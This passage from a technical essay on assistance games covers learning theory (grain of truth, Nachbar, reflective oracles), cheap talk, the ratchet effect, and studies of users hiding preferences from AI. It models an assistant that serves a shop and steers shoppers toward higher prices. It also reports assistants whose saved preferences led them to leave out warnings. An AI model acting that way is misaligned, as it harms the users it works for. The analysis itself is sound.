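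The reply is therefore right about a defect in literal assistants, but it doesn't overturn the finding about people. An assistant could instead give both kinds of human some probability. In the block example, it would then choose whichever response was better for the given b and t. It would need a good estimate of t, however, and the mixture that Milli and Dragan tried on real recordings brought no improvement. Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier to teach. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) cites evidence that the mismatch between how people teach and what robots expect is systematic rather than random. If so, designers can measure the mismatch with the people who will use the assistant, instead of using a theory of ideal teachers to predict how those people will teach.

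## When each agent's model has to contain the other's model

The literal assistant in the block-building game puts all its prior probability on plain humans. Someone who works out how that assistant interprets blocks and chooses them accordingly is no longer a plain human, so the assistant's model of them is wrong. A designer can add this adapted human to the prior, but that changes what the assistant does, and people who adapt to the new assistant may act differently again. To correctly model people who adapt to it, an assistant needs a prior that already includes the human who best-responds to an assistant with that same prior.

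*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) traces this circle for two players who each keep a list of policies that the other might follow. Player 1's best policy depends on Player 1's list, but Player 2's list may not include it. If Player 2 adds it, Player 2's beliefs change, and Player 2's best policy may change to one that is missing from Player 1's list. If Player 1 adds that policy, Player 1's best policy may change too. The additions stop only when the lists reach a *fixed point*, where they already contain the best policies that result from them.

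The I-POMDP avoids the circularity by stopping the nested models at a chosen depth. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that there is also a trivial fixed point, in which each player's list contains only the other's policy and the two policies are best responses to each other. The pedagogic human and the pragmatic assistant form such a pair under Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's conditions. But these players have nothing to learn about each other's policies, and such an assistant can misread people who aren't teaching. A useful prior has to include many humans who don't respond to the assistant as well as the one who does.

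### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat the same game forever without initially knowing each other's policies. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees what the others do, updates by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to their beliefs. If each player's prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning it gives positive probability, however small, to the others' actual policies, the players learn to predict each other. Their play then comes close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's policy is a best response to the others'.

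A small probability is enough because a Bayesian player's predictions are a weighted average over all the policies on the list. If the prior gives the true policy a weight of w, the player's probability for any sequence of actions is at least w times the true probability. The player's predictions can therefore fall behind those of someone who knows the true policy by at most log₂(1/w) bits in total, however long the game lasts. If w is zero, there is no limit. For a weight of one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits, which is the loss from giving even odds 20 times to something the true policy makes certain.

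Kalai and Lehrer's example uses the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but in any single round each gains by defecting. Suppose each player expects the other to use a strategy from a particular list. Each strategy on the list is to cooperate until a set round, which may never come, and then defect permanently, switching earlier if the opponent defects. Someone who expects a defection in round 10 may want to defect in round 9. After any defection, the best response is to defect forever. The list includes both responses, so it contains a best response to any belief about when the other player will defect.

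If one player first defects in round 6 and the other had planned to do so in round 9, both defect from round 7 onward. They come to predict this correctly, but they earn less than they would have by cooperating. The theorem guarantees that play approaches an equilibrium, which may be a poor one. An assistance game can also reach a poor equilibrium, as Hadfield-Menell's lava example showed.

### Why a longer list doesn't help

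The prisoner's dilemma list was tailored to one game. Nachbar (1996) asked in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* whether players could get a grain of truth simply by being cautious and giving some probability to a broad range of policies.

His example is *matching pennies*. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and Player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose each player considers three policies for the other: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin toss every round. Bayes' rule lets them learn to predict any of the three. But a player who learns that the other always shows heads should show the side that wins against heads, and should switch sides if the other always shows tails. None of the three policies adjusts like this, so neither player's best policy is on the other's list.

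If policies that adjust are added to the lists, the players can predict more kinds of behavior, but exploiting those predictions takes a policy more complicated than any of those added. Nachbar proves that this problem remains however long the lists get. For any policy without randomness that Player 1 follows, Player 2 has one that beats it in every round. If Player 1's policy is optimal, Player 1 must be practically certain that Player 2 won't use the one that beats it. But if the lists treat both players alike and include the simple variants of every policy on them, then lists that include Player 1's policy also include the one that beats it. So either the players can't learn to predict every policy on their lists, or their best responses aren't on the lists.

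A list of every possible policy also fails, because for any method a player uses to predict the next action, some policy always takes the action that the method gives a lower probability.

The theorem covers games in which neither player has an action that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other does, provided that the players care mainly about the near future. In matching pennies and many other games, it holds however patient they are. Nachbar points out that the theorem shows only that caution can't rule out a failure to learn, not that failure is certain or even likely. In 2005 he extended the result to players who settle for nearly optimal policies.

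In *fictitious play*, an old model of learning, both players use a fixed-policy model of each other. In matching pennies, for example, each assumes that the other shows heads with some unknown but constant probability. Each comes to believe that the other is tossing a fair coin, although typically neither is randomizing at all. In some larger games, play follows cycles that are obvious to an outside analyst but that the players never detect. More sophisticated beliefs can help, but according to Nachbar, "some degree of naiveté is unavoidable".

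Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, obtained a stronger result for a narrower class of games, with no restriction on what players believe or how they learn. In their version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner a treat. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, a milk shake. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who showed heads. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat. For players who think only about the current round, the argument goes like this:

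1. If A is confident that B will show tails, A shows tails too. If B predicts well, B foresees this and shows heads, so A was wrong. For both to predict well, at least one of them has to randomize.
2. A rational player randomizes only when both options are worth exactly the same.
3. Suppose B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127. B is indifferent only if 0.127 × (value of buying a cone) + 0.873 × (value of eating chips) equals 0.127 × (value of drinking a coke) + 0.873 × (value of buying a shake).
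4. B's prediction depends only on B's initial beliefs and the record of play, and only finitely many records are possible by any given round. The values can be any real numbers within a range, so the probability that they satisfy one of these equations exactly is zero.

Foster and Young extend the argument to players who plan ahead. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near an equilibrium.

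This construction depends on opposed interests, so it doesn't carry over to assistance games. When two players share a reward, there is always an optimal pair of deterministic policies, so neither player needs to be unpredictable to the other. Nachbar's problem is harder to dismiss because it also arises when the players want to coordinate.

Suppose both players earn 1 if their coins match and lose 1 if they don't, and they consider the same three policies as before. In the first round, Player 1 shows heads and Player 2 shows tails. Each now thinks that the other either always shows that side or tosses a coin, so Player 1 switches to tails and Player 2 to heads, and they fail to match again. Each has now seen the other show both sides and concludes that the other is tossing a coin. Every choice is equally good against a coin toss, so neither has a reason to switch, and they can go on failing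 to match forever. If they do, after 20 more rounds each has seen the other show the same side every time, which a fair coin would do about once in a million tries. Both remain certain that the other is tossing a coin, because they have ruled out the other two policies. Nachbar concedes that real people would probably find another way to communicate.

### When every model in the prior is wrong

A Bayesian whose prior lacks a grain of truth keeps updating and may become very confident. The belief tends to settle on whichever model on the list fits the evidence best. The usual measure of fit is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*

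D = Σ p(x) × log[p(x) / m(x)], summed over x

where p(x) is the true probability of an outcome x and m(x) is the model's. D is zero for a perfect model and grows as the fit gets worse.

In a game, the evidence depends on the players' actions, which depend on their beliefs. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines an equilibrium for players whose models may be wrong. Each player's policy is optimal given their belief, and each belief is the one, among those the player considers possible, that best fits the outcomes these policies produce. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' models can be correct.

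The two-goal example shows how an assistant's wrong model can sustain itself. Suppose the assistant helps many users, each with a new goal, and each user signals twice. As in the earlier example of responsive users, signals are right 90% of the time if the assistant acts on the first signal and 70% of the time if it waits. Users know from experience which it does. The assistant considers only two models. In one, every user's signals are right 80% of the time, and in the other, they are random. The assistant doesn't observe payoffs, so it judges accuracy by how often a user's two signals agree. The 80% model predicts agreement 68% of the time, and the random model predicts 50%.

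| What the assistant does after one signal | Users' accuracy | Signals agree | D for the 80% model | D for the random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 70% | 58% | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| Acts | 90% | 82% | 0.050 | 0.222 |

If the assistant waits, the random model fits better. An assistant that thinks signals are random has no reason to act, so users stay careless and their signals continue to look random. If it acts, the 80% model fits better, which gives it a reason to keep acting. Both beliefs are wrong, but either can last, and which one the assistant settles on depends on its prior and its luck with early users. It earns 0.5 in the first round if it waits and 0.8 if it acts.

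A longer list of constant accuracies would not help the assistant that waits. With 70% on the list, it would learn the correct accuracy but still wait after one signal, because 70% is below the 75% threshold. Its model would fit everything it observed but still mispredict what would happen if it acted. To do better, it needs to consider users whose accuracy depends on its behavior, and give them enough weight that acting is worth trying.

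### Programs that can predict each other

If two computer programs each simulate the other before deciding what to do, neither ever finishes. Wyeth and colleagues, building on a 2016 paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, avoid this regress with a *reflective oracle*. This hypothetical device can answer questions of the form "Does this program output heads with a probability above p?", even about programs that consult the same device. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

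That exception prevents contradictions. A program could query the oracle about whether its own output is more likely than not to be heads, and then do the opposite. Any fixed answer would be false, because the program outputs tails after a yes and heads after a no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs heads with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

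Wyeth and colleagues use the oracle to build a list of policies with a grain of truth:

1. The list contains every policy that a program can compute with the oracle's help, which includes every policy that a program can compute without it.
2. The list also contains a mixture that gives some weight to each of these policies, and each player uses it as a prior.
3. A program can find a best response to this prior by estimating how good each action is and asking the oracle to compare them. If two actions are equally good, the oracle's random answer breaks the tie.
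4. The best response is therefore on the list too, each player gives it positive probability, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies.

The construction avoids both impossibility results. Nachbar assumes that if a list contains a randomizing policy, it also contains a deterministic policy that always picks an action the randomizing one might have taken. The oracle's list includes randomizing policies with no such deterministic counterpart. Foster and Young's result requires payoffs that can be any real number, which the construction excludes. The oracle can also adjust the players' beliefs so that two actions have exactly equal value.

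The players don't need to know the game. In an unknown game, a Bayesian player may never try an action that looks dangerous, and so never learn that it is safe. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use *Thompson sampling* for unknown games. Each player draws one hypothesis at random from their belief, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. The probability that each player is playing close to a best response then approaches one. This result doesn't cover the assistant in the two-goal example, because it assumes that players see their own reward in every round, and the assistant does not.

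The policies are *limit-computable*, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of approximations that converge on the right answer. The construction is therefore more than a proof that some suitable list exists. But nobody can tell how close the current approximation is, and there is no bound on how long a good one will take.

A deeper difficulty is that all the players must use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, which can answer some questions differently, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that everyone shares one. They speculate that the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture. A person and an assistant who shared an oracle would already have agreed on how to resolve every case in which several answers are consistent.

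Meulemans and colleagues instead have an agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Its hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent itself, so its actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs, such an agent can reason that its copy will make the same choice, and so cooperate. They prove that there is a predictor that can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. When the prior has a grain of truth, the agents approach an equilibrium in which each does what is best given its beliefs, including beliefs about how its own choices are correlated with those of others.

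This equilibrium can differ from Nash's, and its quality depends on how accurate those beliefs about similarity are. Two copies of a program that had to choose between equally good codes could expect to choose the same one. A person and an assistant are much less alike, and an assistant that overestimated their similarity would expect the person to interpret a signal the same way it does.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, addresses only prediction. *Solomonoff induction* is an idealized method that predicts a sequence by averaging over all programs that might have produced it, with more weight on shorter ones. The ordinary version's forecasts are in general only limit-computable, so a hypothesis that uses them may not be among those programs. With a reflective oracle, programs can compute the predictor's forecasts to any chosen accuracy, so the average also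 includes hypotheses that programs build from those forecasts.

Kusum uses this property to show that the predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of a process. For example, every second digit of a sequence might repeat the digit before it, while the others follow no computable pattern. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even this, if someone chooses the free digits by looking at its forecasts, although a normalized version succeeds. Kusum compares the oracle-based predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever the rule applies and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. That hypothesis is on the predictor's list, which limits how far the predictor can fall behind it. Let d_t be the distance between forecast t and what the rule allows. Then

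2 × E[Σ d_t²] ≤ (K + C) × ln 2

where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule and C is a constant that does not depend on the rule. If K + C were 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts that missed by more than 0.1 would be at most about 3,500, however long the sequence.

An assistant with such a predictor could learn that someone always removes a misplaced block at once, even if it can't predict what they will build next. It would then not need a complete model of the person. But the theorem covers only forecasts, not how an assistant should act on them, and it too relies on the oracle.

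### Coordination is easier than competition

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's learning requirement is too strong. Nachbar's proof relies on an opponent who beats a given policy in every round, which Norman calls an "evil twin". In a coordination game, an evil twin also harms itself, so no player trying to do well would act like one. Players who optimize need to be able to learn only the kind of play that optimizing produces.

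Under this weaker requirement, the conflict between prediction and optimization remains in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, at least for impatient players, but disappears in many coordination games. Norman proves this for games in which two players have the same options and the equilibria of a single round are exactly the cases where they choose the same one. Each player starts with a uniform prior over all policies that remember at most a fixed number of past rounds. If that number is large enough, there are nearly optimal policies that the players learn to predict and that lead them close to an equilibrium.

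The proof uses policies that choose at random until the players happen to match and then repeat the match. The two players who kept missing each other could have used such policies to coordinate. With two options, they would have had a 50% chance of matching in each round and about a 3% chance of still not having matched after five rounds.

Assistance games are closely related to these games. Norman's negative result never applies when both players know a shared reward, because a partner's best response to any action also gives the player who took it the best outcome that action can have. But an assistant doesn't know the reward at the start, whereas Norman's players know their own payoffs. The positive result also depends on a known limit to the players' memory, since without one a policy could always do something new later. And it shows that suitable policies exist, but not that every sensible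 player would follow one. It gives good reason to think that a human and an assistant can learn to understand each other, but doesn't guarantee that a particular pair will.

### Missing users and competing conventions

The impossibility theorems describe players with unlimited computing power who play forever. Most people in guessing games reason only one or two steps ahead, so an assistant rarely needs to represent an endless chain of mutual prediction. But people can also adapt by trial and error, so each version of an assistant can change the behavior that the next version has to model. For example, AssistanceZero's human model is based on recordings that lack any habits people develop with the finished assistant. A designer could record people using that assistant and train a new one on the recordings. But the new assistant would handle corrections differently, and if its users developed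 new habits in response, the recordings would be out of date again. If people's behavior stops changing from one version to the next, the designer has found a fixed point. None of these theorems guarantees that this will happen.

An assistant's prior may leave out the policy the user actually follows. The probability the assistant gave to what the user did is a better test of this than its confidence, since the players who kept missing each other were completely certain. If a simple outside model, such as "the user repeats their last choice", predicts the user much better, the prior is probably missing the right policy.

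Even a prior that contains the real user doesn't determine which convention the players will use. With four goals and four signals, there are 24 ways to give each goal its own signal, and with ten of each there are more than 3.6 million. Each works perfectly if both players use it. In the two-goal example, the signal "A" could mean goal A or goal B. An assistant that reverses the meanings and acts on the first signal earns −0.6 on average instead of 0.6. As in the lava example, the human signaling at random and the assistant ignoring the signals is also an equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem allows any of these outcomes. Nachbar describes a related 1992 result by Canning, which shows that players can reason consistently about each other if they limit themselves to certain ways of deciding, but that each such limit includes a rule for choosing among equilibria.

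Something outside the mathematics therefore has to determine the convention. Ordinary words already have established meanings. For a new button or gesture, the designer can choose a meaning and tell people what it is. It also helps if only one side adapts at a time. If Player 2 had kept showing tails after the first miss while Player 1 switched, they would have matched from the second round onward. A person can see what an assistant does with a signal, but the assistant often can't see whether its action was right. So when a signal has no established meaning, the assistant may do better to keep its interpretation steady while people learn it.

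## Humans who have reason to hide what they want

A pedagogic human reveals their goal because the assistant will use the information for their benefit. As long as the two share a reward and the assistant reads signals correctly, the human gains nothing by hiding the goal, because an assistant that knows it can do everything that one that doesn't can, and the human benefits from anything it does better. But an assistant may also work for someone else. The software that helps a person choose a phone may earn a commission from the shop, and the software that helps them write a report may belong to their employer. What they tell it may be kept after the task is done, or appear in a document that other people read.

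*Strategic opacity* means acting so that an observer learns less about one's type, because being known can bring harm. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) reports harms that users fear: staff reading their chats, models repeating private details to strangers, and companies selling their data to brokers and advertisers.

A record can also do harm when nobody intends it. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) describes assistants that save a remark such as "keep it brief" and apply it to later questions about health or money, which can lead them to omit a warning. In one test, where the choices depended on the user's values, two models never picked an option without mentioning the trade-off when their memory was neutral, but did in 80–95% of answers when it contained a planted preference.

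### Using a secret gives it away

In the 1960s, Aumann and Maschler began to study repeated games in which only one player knows which game they are playing. Renault (2008) works through a small example in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. Chance picks type 1 or type 2 with equal probability, and only Player 1 is told which. In each round, Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom while Player 2 chooses Left or Right. Player 1 wins 1 from Player 2 if they play Top and Left under type 1, or Bottom and Right under type 2. Otherwise, both get 0. Both players see the actions, but Player 2 does not see the payoffs.

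Suppose Player 1 uses the information, so that type 1 plays Top and type 2 plays Bottom. In the first round Player 2 can only guess, and Player 1 gains 1/2 on average. But that first action reveals Player 1's type, so from the second round on, Player 2 plays Right against type 1 and Left against type 2, and Player 1 gains nothing more.

If Player 1 instead ignores the information and tosses a coin in every round, Player 2 learns nothing. Whichever column Player 2 picks, it has the payoff for Player 1's type half the time, and the coin picks the matching row half the time, so Player 1 earns an average of 1/4 a round. After two rounds, Player 1 has earned 1/2 with either method. After 100 rounds, Player 1 has earned 25 by ignoring the information, compared with 1/2 by using it. If both players know which round is the last, Player 1 can do slightly better by tossing the coin until the last round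 and using the information then, when Player 2 can no longer exploit it. In a game without a known end, a patient Player 1 can't average more than 1/4 a round.

Sometimes it pays to reveal a little. In another of Renault's examples, Player 2 has three columns, and Player 1's payoffs are:

| Type and row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Type 1, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
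| Type 2, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Type 2, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If Player 2 knows the type, they play Middle against type 1 and Left against type 2, and Player 1 gets 0. If Player 2 knows nothing about the type, they can hold Player 1 to an average of 0 by playing Right. Player 1 does better by picking a row at the start and repeating it forever, where type 1 picks Top with probability 3/4 and type 2 picks it with probability 1/4. After seeing Top, Player 2 assigns probability 3/4 to type 1. Left, Middle and Right then give Player 1 an average of 3, 1 and 1, so Player 1 averages at least 1 a round. After seeing Bottom, Player 2 assigns probability 3/4 to type 2, and Player 1 again averages at least 1 a round.

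Aumann and Maschler found a general formula for the best mix of revealing and hiding. Let p be Player 2's belief and u(p) what Player 1 can earn per round while revealing nothing. By choosing how the first action depends on the type, Player 1 can split Player 2's belief into any set of beliefs p_s, reached with probabilities λ_s, that average to p. In the long run, Player 1 can therefore earn

cav u(p) = max Σ λ_s × u(p_s), where Σ λ_s × p_s = p

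and no more. In the coin-tossing game u(p) is p(1 − p), which no splitting can improve, so total secrecy is best. The limit holds because a belief cannot keep moving. With two types at even odds, Player 2's belief in type 1 changes by at most 1/(2√T) per round on average over T rounds, or 0.05 over 100 rounds. Eventually Player 1 has to behave almost the same whatever their type. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) proved that the same formula gives the most that Player 1 can guarantee under a broader class of long-run payoffs.

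In both games Player 1's type stays constant, as the fixed-policy model assumes, but Player 1's behavior depends on whether Player 2 learns from it. In the coin-tossing game, type 1 would play Top in every round against an opponent who ignored earlier rounds. An analyst could record those rounds and fit an accurate policy to them. If Player 2 began using that policy to infer the type, the policy would be wrong from the first round of the next game, because Player 1 would start tossing coins.

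### Messages grow vaguer as interests diverge

These games pit the players directly against each other, while an assistant with a second client usually still tries to help its user do fairly well. Economists study such partly shared interests using models of *cheap talk*, in which one player knows something and sends a free, uncheckable message to another player, who then acts. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* shows that the message can reveal everything in equilibrium when both players want the same outcome, but that when their interests are exactly opposed, they do no better than if the message meant nothing.

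*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the sender's and receiver's interests partly align, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose a shopper's ideal price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The shopper describes it to an assistant, which then recommends a product. The assistant also serves the shop, so its ideal price is d dollars higher than the shopper's. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the product's price and that side's ideal price.

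Honest reports of an exact price can't last. If d is 100 and the assistant takes every number at face value, someone who wants to pay $600 will ask for $500, because the assistant will add $100. Once the assistant allows for this, the shopper has a reason to ask for even less. A vague message avoids the problem. If the shopper reports only "below $700" or "above $700", the assistant recommends the middle of that range plus $100, which is $450 or $950. A shopper whose ideal price is exactly $700 is $250 away from both. Shoppers with a lower ideal price prefer the $450 product and those with a higher one prefer the $950 product, so nobody gains by lying.

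The same reasoning applies at each boundary, so every range is 4d narrower than the one below it. The number of ranges N must satisfy 2N(N − 1)d < 1,000.

| Extra spending the assistant wants | Most ranges possible | What the shopper reveals |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | no limit | the exact price |
| $10 | 7 | ranges from $263 wide at the bottom to $23 at the top |
| $50 | 3 | below $533, $533–867, or above $867 |
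| $100 | 2 | below or above $700 |
| $250 | 1 | nothing |

This vagueness hurts the shopper too. At d = 100, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the recommendation and the ideal price is $202. The gap would be $306 with no message, but only $100 if the shopper could commit to giving an honest number. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the shopper knows their own ideal price, both players would prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges. They may not reach it, because there is always an equilibrium in which the assistant ignores the message.

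A designer who measured how shoppers talk to an assistant that earns no commission would find that they name exact prices. That measurement would no longer be valid once the shop introduced a commission and shoppers heard about it.

### Holding back from a learner

Factory managers with production targets learned to produce less than they could, because a good year would raise the next year's target. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. It appears wherever one person uses what they learn about another to ask more of them later.

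*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who offers the same buyer an item over many rounds, as happens with online advertising space. In each round, the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or refuses. Suppose the item is always worth 0.8 to the buyer, which the seller doesn't know. A buyer who accepts any price up to 0.8 soon teaches the seller to charge about 0.8, and gains almost nothing. The buyer could instead refuse any price above 0.1 until the seller charges no more than that. If this takes 100 of 1,000 rounds, the buyer gains at least 0.7 in each of the remaining 900, or at least 630 in total.

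The usual test for a learning algorithm compares its revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned, given the buyer's actual behavior. The deceived seller passes this test because no price above 0.1 would have earned anything from this buyer. Amin and colleagues therefore define *strategic regret* as the revenue lost compared with charging an honest buyer the best fixed price.

The loss depends on how patient the buyer is. Let the buyer give a gain in round t the weight γ_t, which is at most 1 and never rises over time, and let T_γ be the sum of the weights. For every pricing algorithm, there is some buyer for whom

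strategic regret ≥ T_γ / 12

With prices between 0 and 1, a buyer who values all 1,200 rounds equally can make the seller lose at least 100. If the buyer's weights shrink by 10% a round, their sum, T_γ, never exceeds 10, and the guaranteed minimum loss stays below 1 however long the game lasts.

If a seller sets prices at random, the buyer has no reason to lie, and the seller soon has a good estimate of what the item is worth to the buyer. But a patient buyer who expects the seller to act on that estimate won't reveal what the item is worth to them. Against a fully patient buyer, the seller does no better than a seller who forgets everything after each round. The proof uses the fact that a buyer can always imitate one who values the item differently.

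Impatient buyers are easier to learn from. One algorithm by Amin and colleagues starts at the highest price and lowers it slightly after each refusal. Another tries every price for a set number of rounds before settling on one, so a buyer who lies must first give up many good purchases. For a buyer whose value never changes, later algorithms reduced the seller's loss over T rounds to the order of log log T, which grows very slowly (*Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders*, 2019).

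The result applies to an assistant only when the assistant's owner gains what the user loses, as with prices or workloads. In those cases, someone who uses the assistant every day is like the patient buyer. For example, an employee who expects to use the same software for years has a reason not to let it record how fast they can work.

### People who know that an algorithm is learning

People change their behavior when they know an algorithm is learning from it, though not always in the way that would earn them the most. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, asked 213 people to respond to 24 offers from a pot of $10. They told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These people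 rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the other 103 did, but treated fairer offers the same way.

Participants sacrificed little. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so refusing $3 meant a 1 in 24 chance of giving up 15 cents. However, the effect also appeared in a second experiment, in which only other people would encounter the AI.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported five such experiments. They also invited people back and told them their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI the first time kept up their changed behavior, so a designer who turned off the learning to see how people naturally behave would not have seen that natural behavior.

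It's less clear that people were acting strategically. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman and colleagues had people train an AI that would respond to their offers in a later session. Accepting unfair offers would have earned them money and taught the AI to accept low offers from them. People rejected the unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they relied on intuition. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool had already raised this possibility about the earlier experiments, saying that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". A model that treated people as patient and calculating would have predicted that they would accept the unfair offers.

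In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) varied what people believed about a music player. All 657 participants heard randomly chosen songs. Those told that the algorithm gave particular weight to likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average in a five-minute session, while those told that it gave weight to how long they listened rated 6.4. The second group also rated about three fewer songs than people who received no description, even though their description never mentioned ratings, so obedience to the instructions can't fully explain the gap. People who expected personal recommendations at the end also rated and skipped more songs than people who thought the study was about the public's taste.

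Most of this behavior was an effort to be understood, but in the survey afterwards some people also described hiding what they liked. Some avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that the algorithm wouldn't flood them with similar ones. Others browsed in private mode or kept several accounts. One YouTube user clicked "like" on videos they disliked and left them playing in an empty room, explaining that "I try to be purposefully unpredictable". About 47% of participants described adapting to algorithms in their own lives, but that figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied widely from run to run.

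A thumbs-up is therefore ambiguous even when the listener's taste hasn't changed. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted more music like the band's other songs. As Cen and colleagues point out, a platform that tests a new algorithm and sees more likes may conclude that people prefer it, when they are actually working harder to correct it.

### What people keep from AI assistants

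Measuring what people hide from AI assistants is harder, because a chat log shows only what they typed. An assistant trained on its own logs also has no data from people who never use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed US adults in February 2026, including some of these non-users. Of the non-users, 79% said concern about how their personal information would be used was a reason they didn't use chatbots, and 54% said it was a major reason.

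Surveys of other people give mixed results on how much they tell AI tools. In Malwarebytes' *90% of people don't trust AI with their data*, 88% of respondents said they do not freely share personal information with AI tools. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, about a third of AI users said they had told a chatbot things they keep from other people. Both companies sell or promote privacy tools, and DuckDuckGo did not weight its results to match the population, according to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots*.

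Usage logs suggest that people disclose a lot to chatbots. In the ChatGPT logs that *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analyzes, 51% of conversations about health contained personal data. Over 35% of turns in which people treated ChatGPT as a companion contained personal data, compared with 18–20% of turns in which they used it as an adviser or assistant. In interviews reported in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants likewise said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and most took no steps to protect their privacy. A few typed instead of speaking because they thought they were more likely to let something slip aloud.

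People who disclose something to an assistant may still have reason to hide it. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports interviews about telling AI assistants about a disability. Six participants found this easier than telling a person, partly because an AI would not judge them. Others found it harder, because they thought of the company behind the assistant as the listener. One cautious participant could turn to a sighted spouse and a paid visual interpreter, and recognized that people without such help might choose to sacrifice their privacy. Two people with the same needs and worries can therefore tell an assistant very different things, depending on who they think will hear and what other help they have. The same person might also start or stop disclosing if the company changed what it did with its records.

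### Hidden goals in the two-goal example

Suppose the person in the two-goal example expects someone else to read the signals, and so chooses each one by tossing a coin. After one "A", the assistant still raises its belief in goal A to 0.8 and does A. Because the signal is unrelated to the goal, this action is right half the time and earns 0 on average, while waiting would have earned 0.5.

The human can also hide by sending "A" every time, whatever the goal. The table gives average payoffs for both methods and what the assistant expected before the first signal.

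| Round | What the assistant expects | Coin-toss signals | Always "A" | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Total | 3.02 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

A person who chooses signals by coin toss does less damage than one who always sends "A", because random signals sometimes cancel out, and the assistant then waits. After five "A" signals in a row, even the earlier assistant that allowed for random signals would be 84% sure, wrongly, that the person who always sends "A" was reliable. Its prior would also need to include a type of person who sends the same signal whatever they want.

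The person also loses by hiding. Honest signals that are right 80% of the time would have earned 0.6 in the first round, so with this assistant it makes sense to toss a coin only if the loss from being known is more than 0.6. If the assistant could tell that the signals were random, it would wait and earn 0.5. The person would then gain by hiding whenever the loss from being known was more than 0.1, so an assistant that handles secrecy better gives more people a reason to hide.

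People who hide what they want can also make the assistant less useful to those who signal honestly. If a share r of people toss coins and everyone else is right 80% of the time, a first signal is right with probability 0.8 − 0.3r. Once r passes one sixth, this falls below the threshold of 0.75, and an assistant that knows r should wait after one signal. The honest people then get 0.5 in the first round instead of 0.6, because the assistant can't yet tell them from the ones who are hiding.

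## Tracking a policy that switches or drifts

People also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the assistant. The cook who felt the cold and gave up on salad changed goals while cooking. A tired person makes more slips, and someone who has made the same dish fifty times takes shortcuts. A policy that changes over time, by sudden switches or gradual drift, is *non-stationary*. *A behavioural transformer for effective collaboration* (2023) writes the human's action probabilities as a function of time. If a robot treats such a human as part of its environment, the rules of that environment keep changing.

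The fixed-policy model can represent a person whose goal switches at a rate that doesn't depend on the assistant. The switching rule can be part of the one human policy drawn at the start, with the current goal as hidden state. The assistant still faces a POMDP. The problem would be less simple if the assistant's actions changed the person. But many assistance models, such as the hidden-goal model of Fern and Tadepalli, leave out the switching rule.

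### A switch after ten signals

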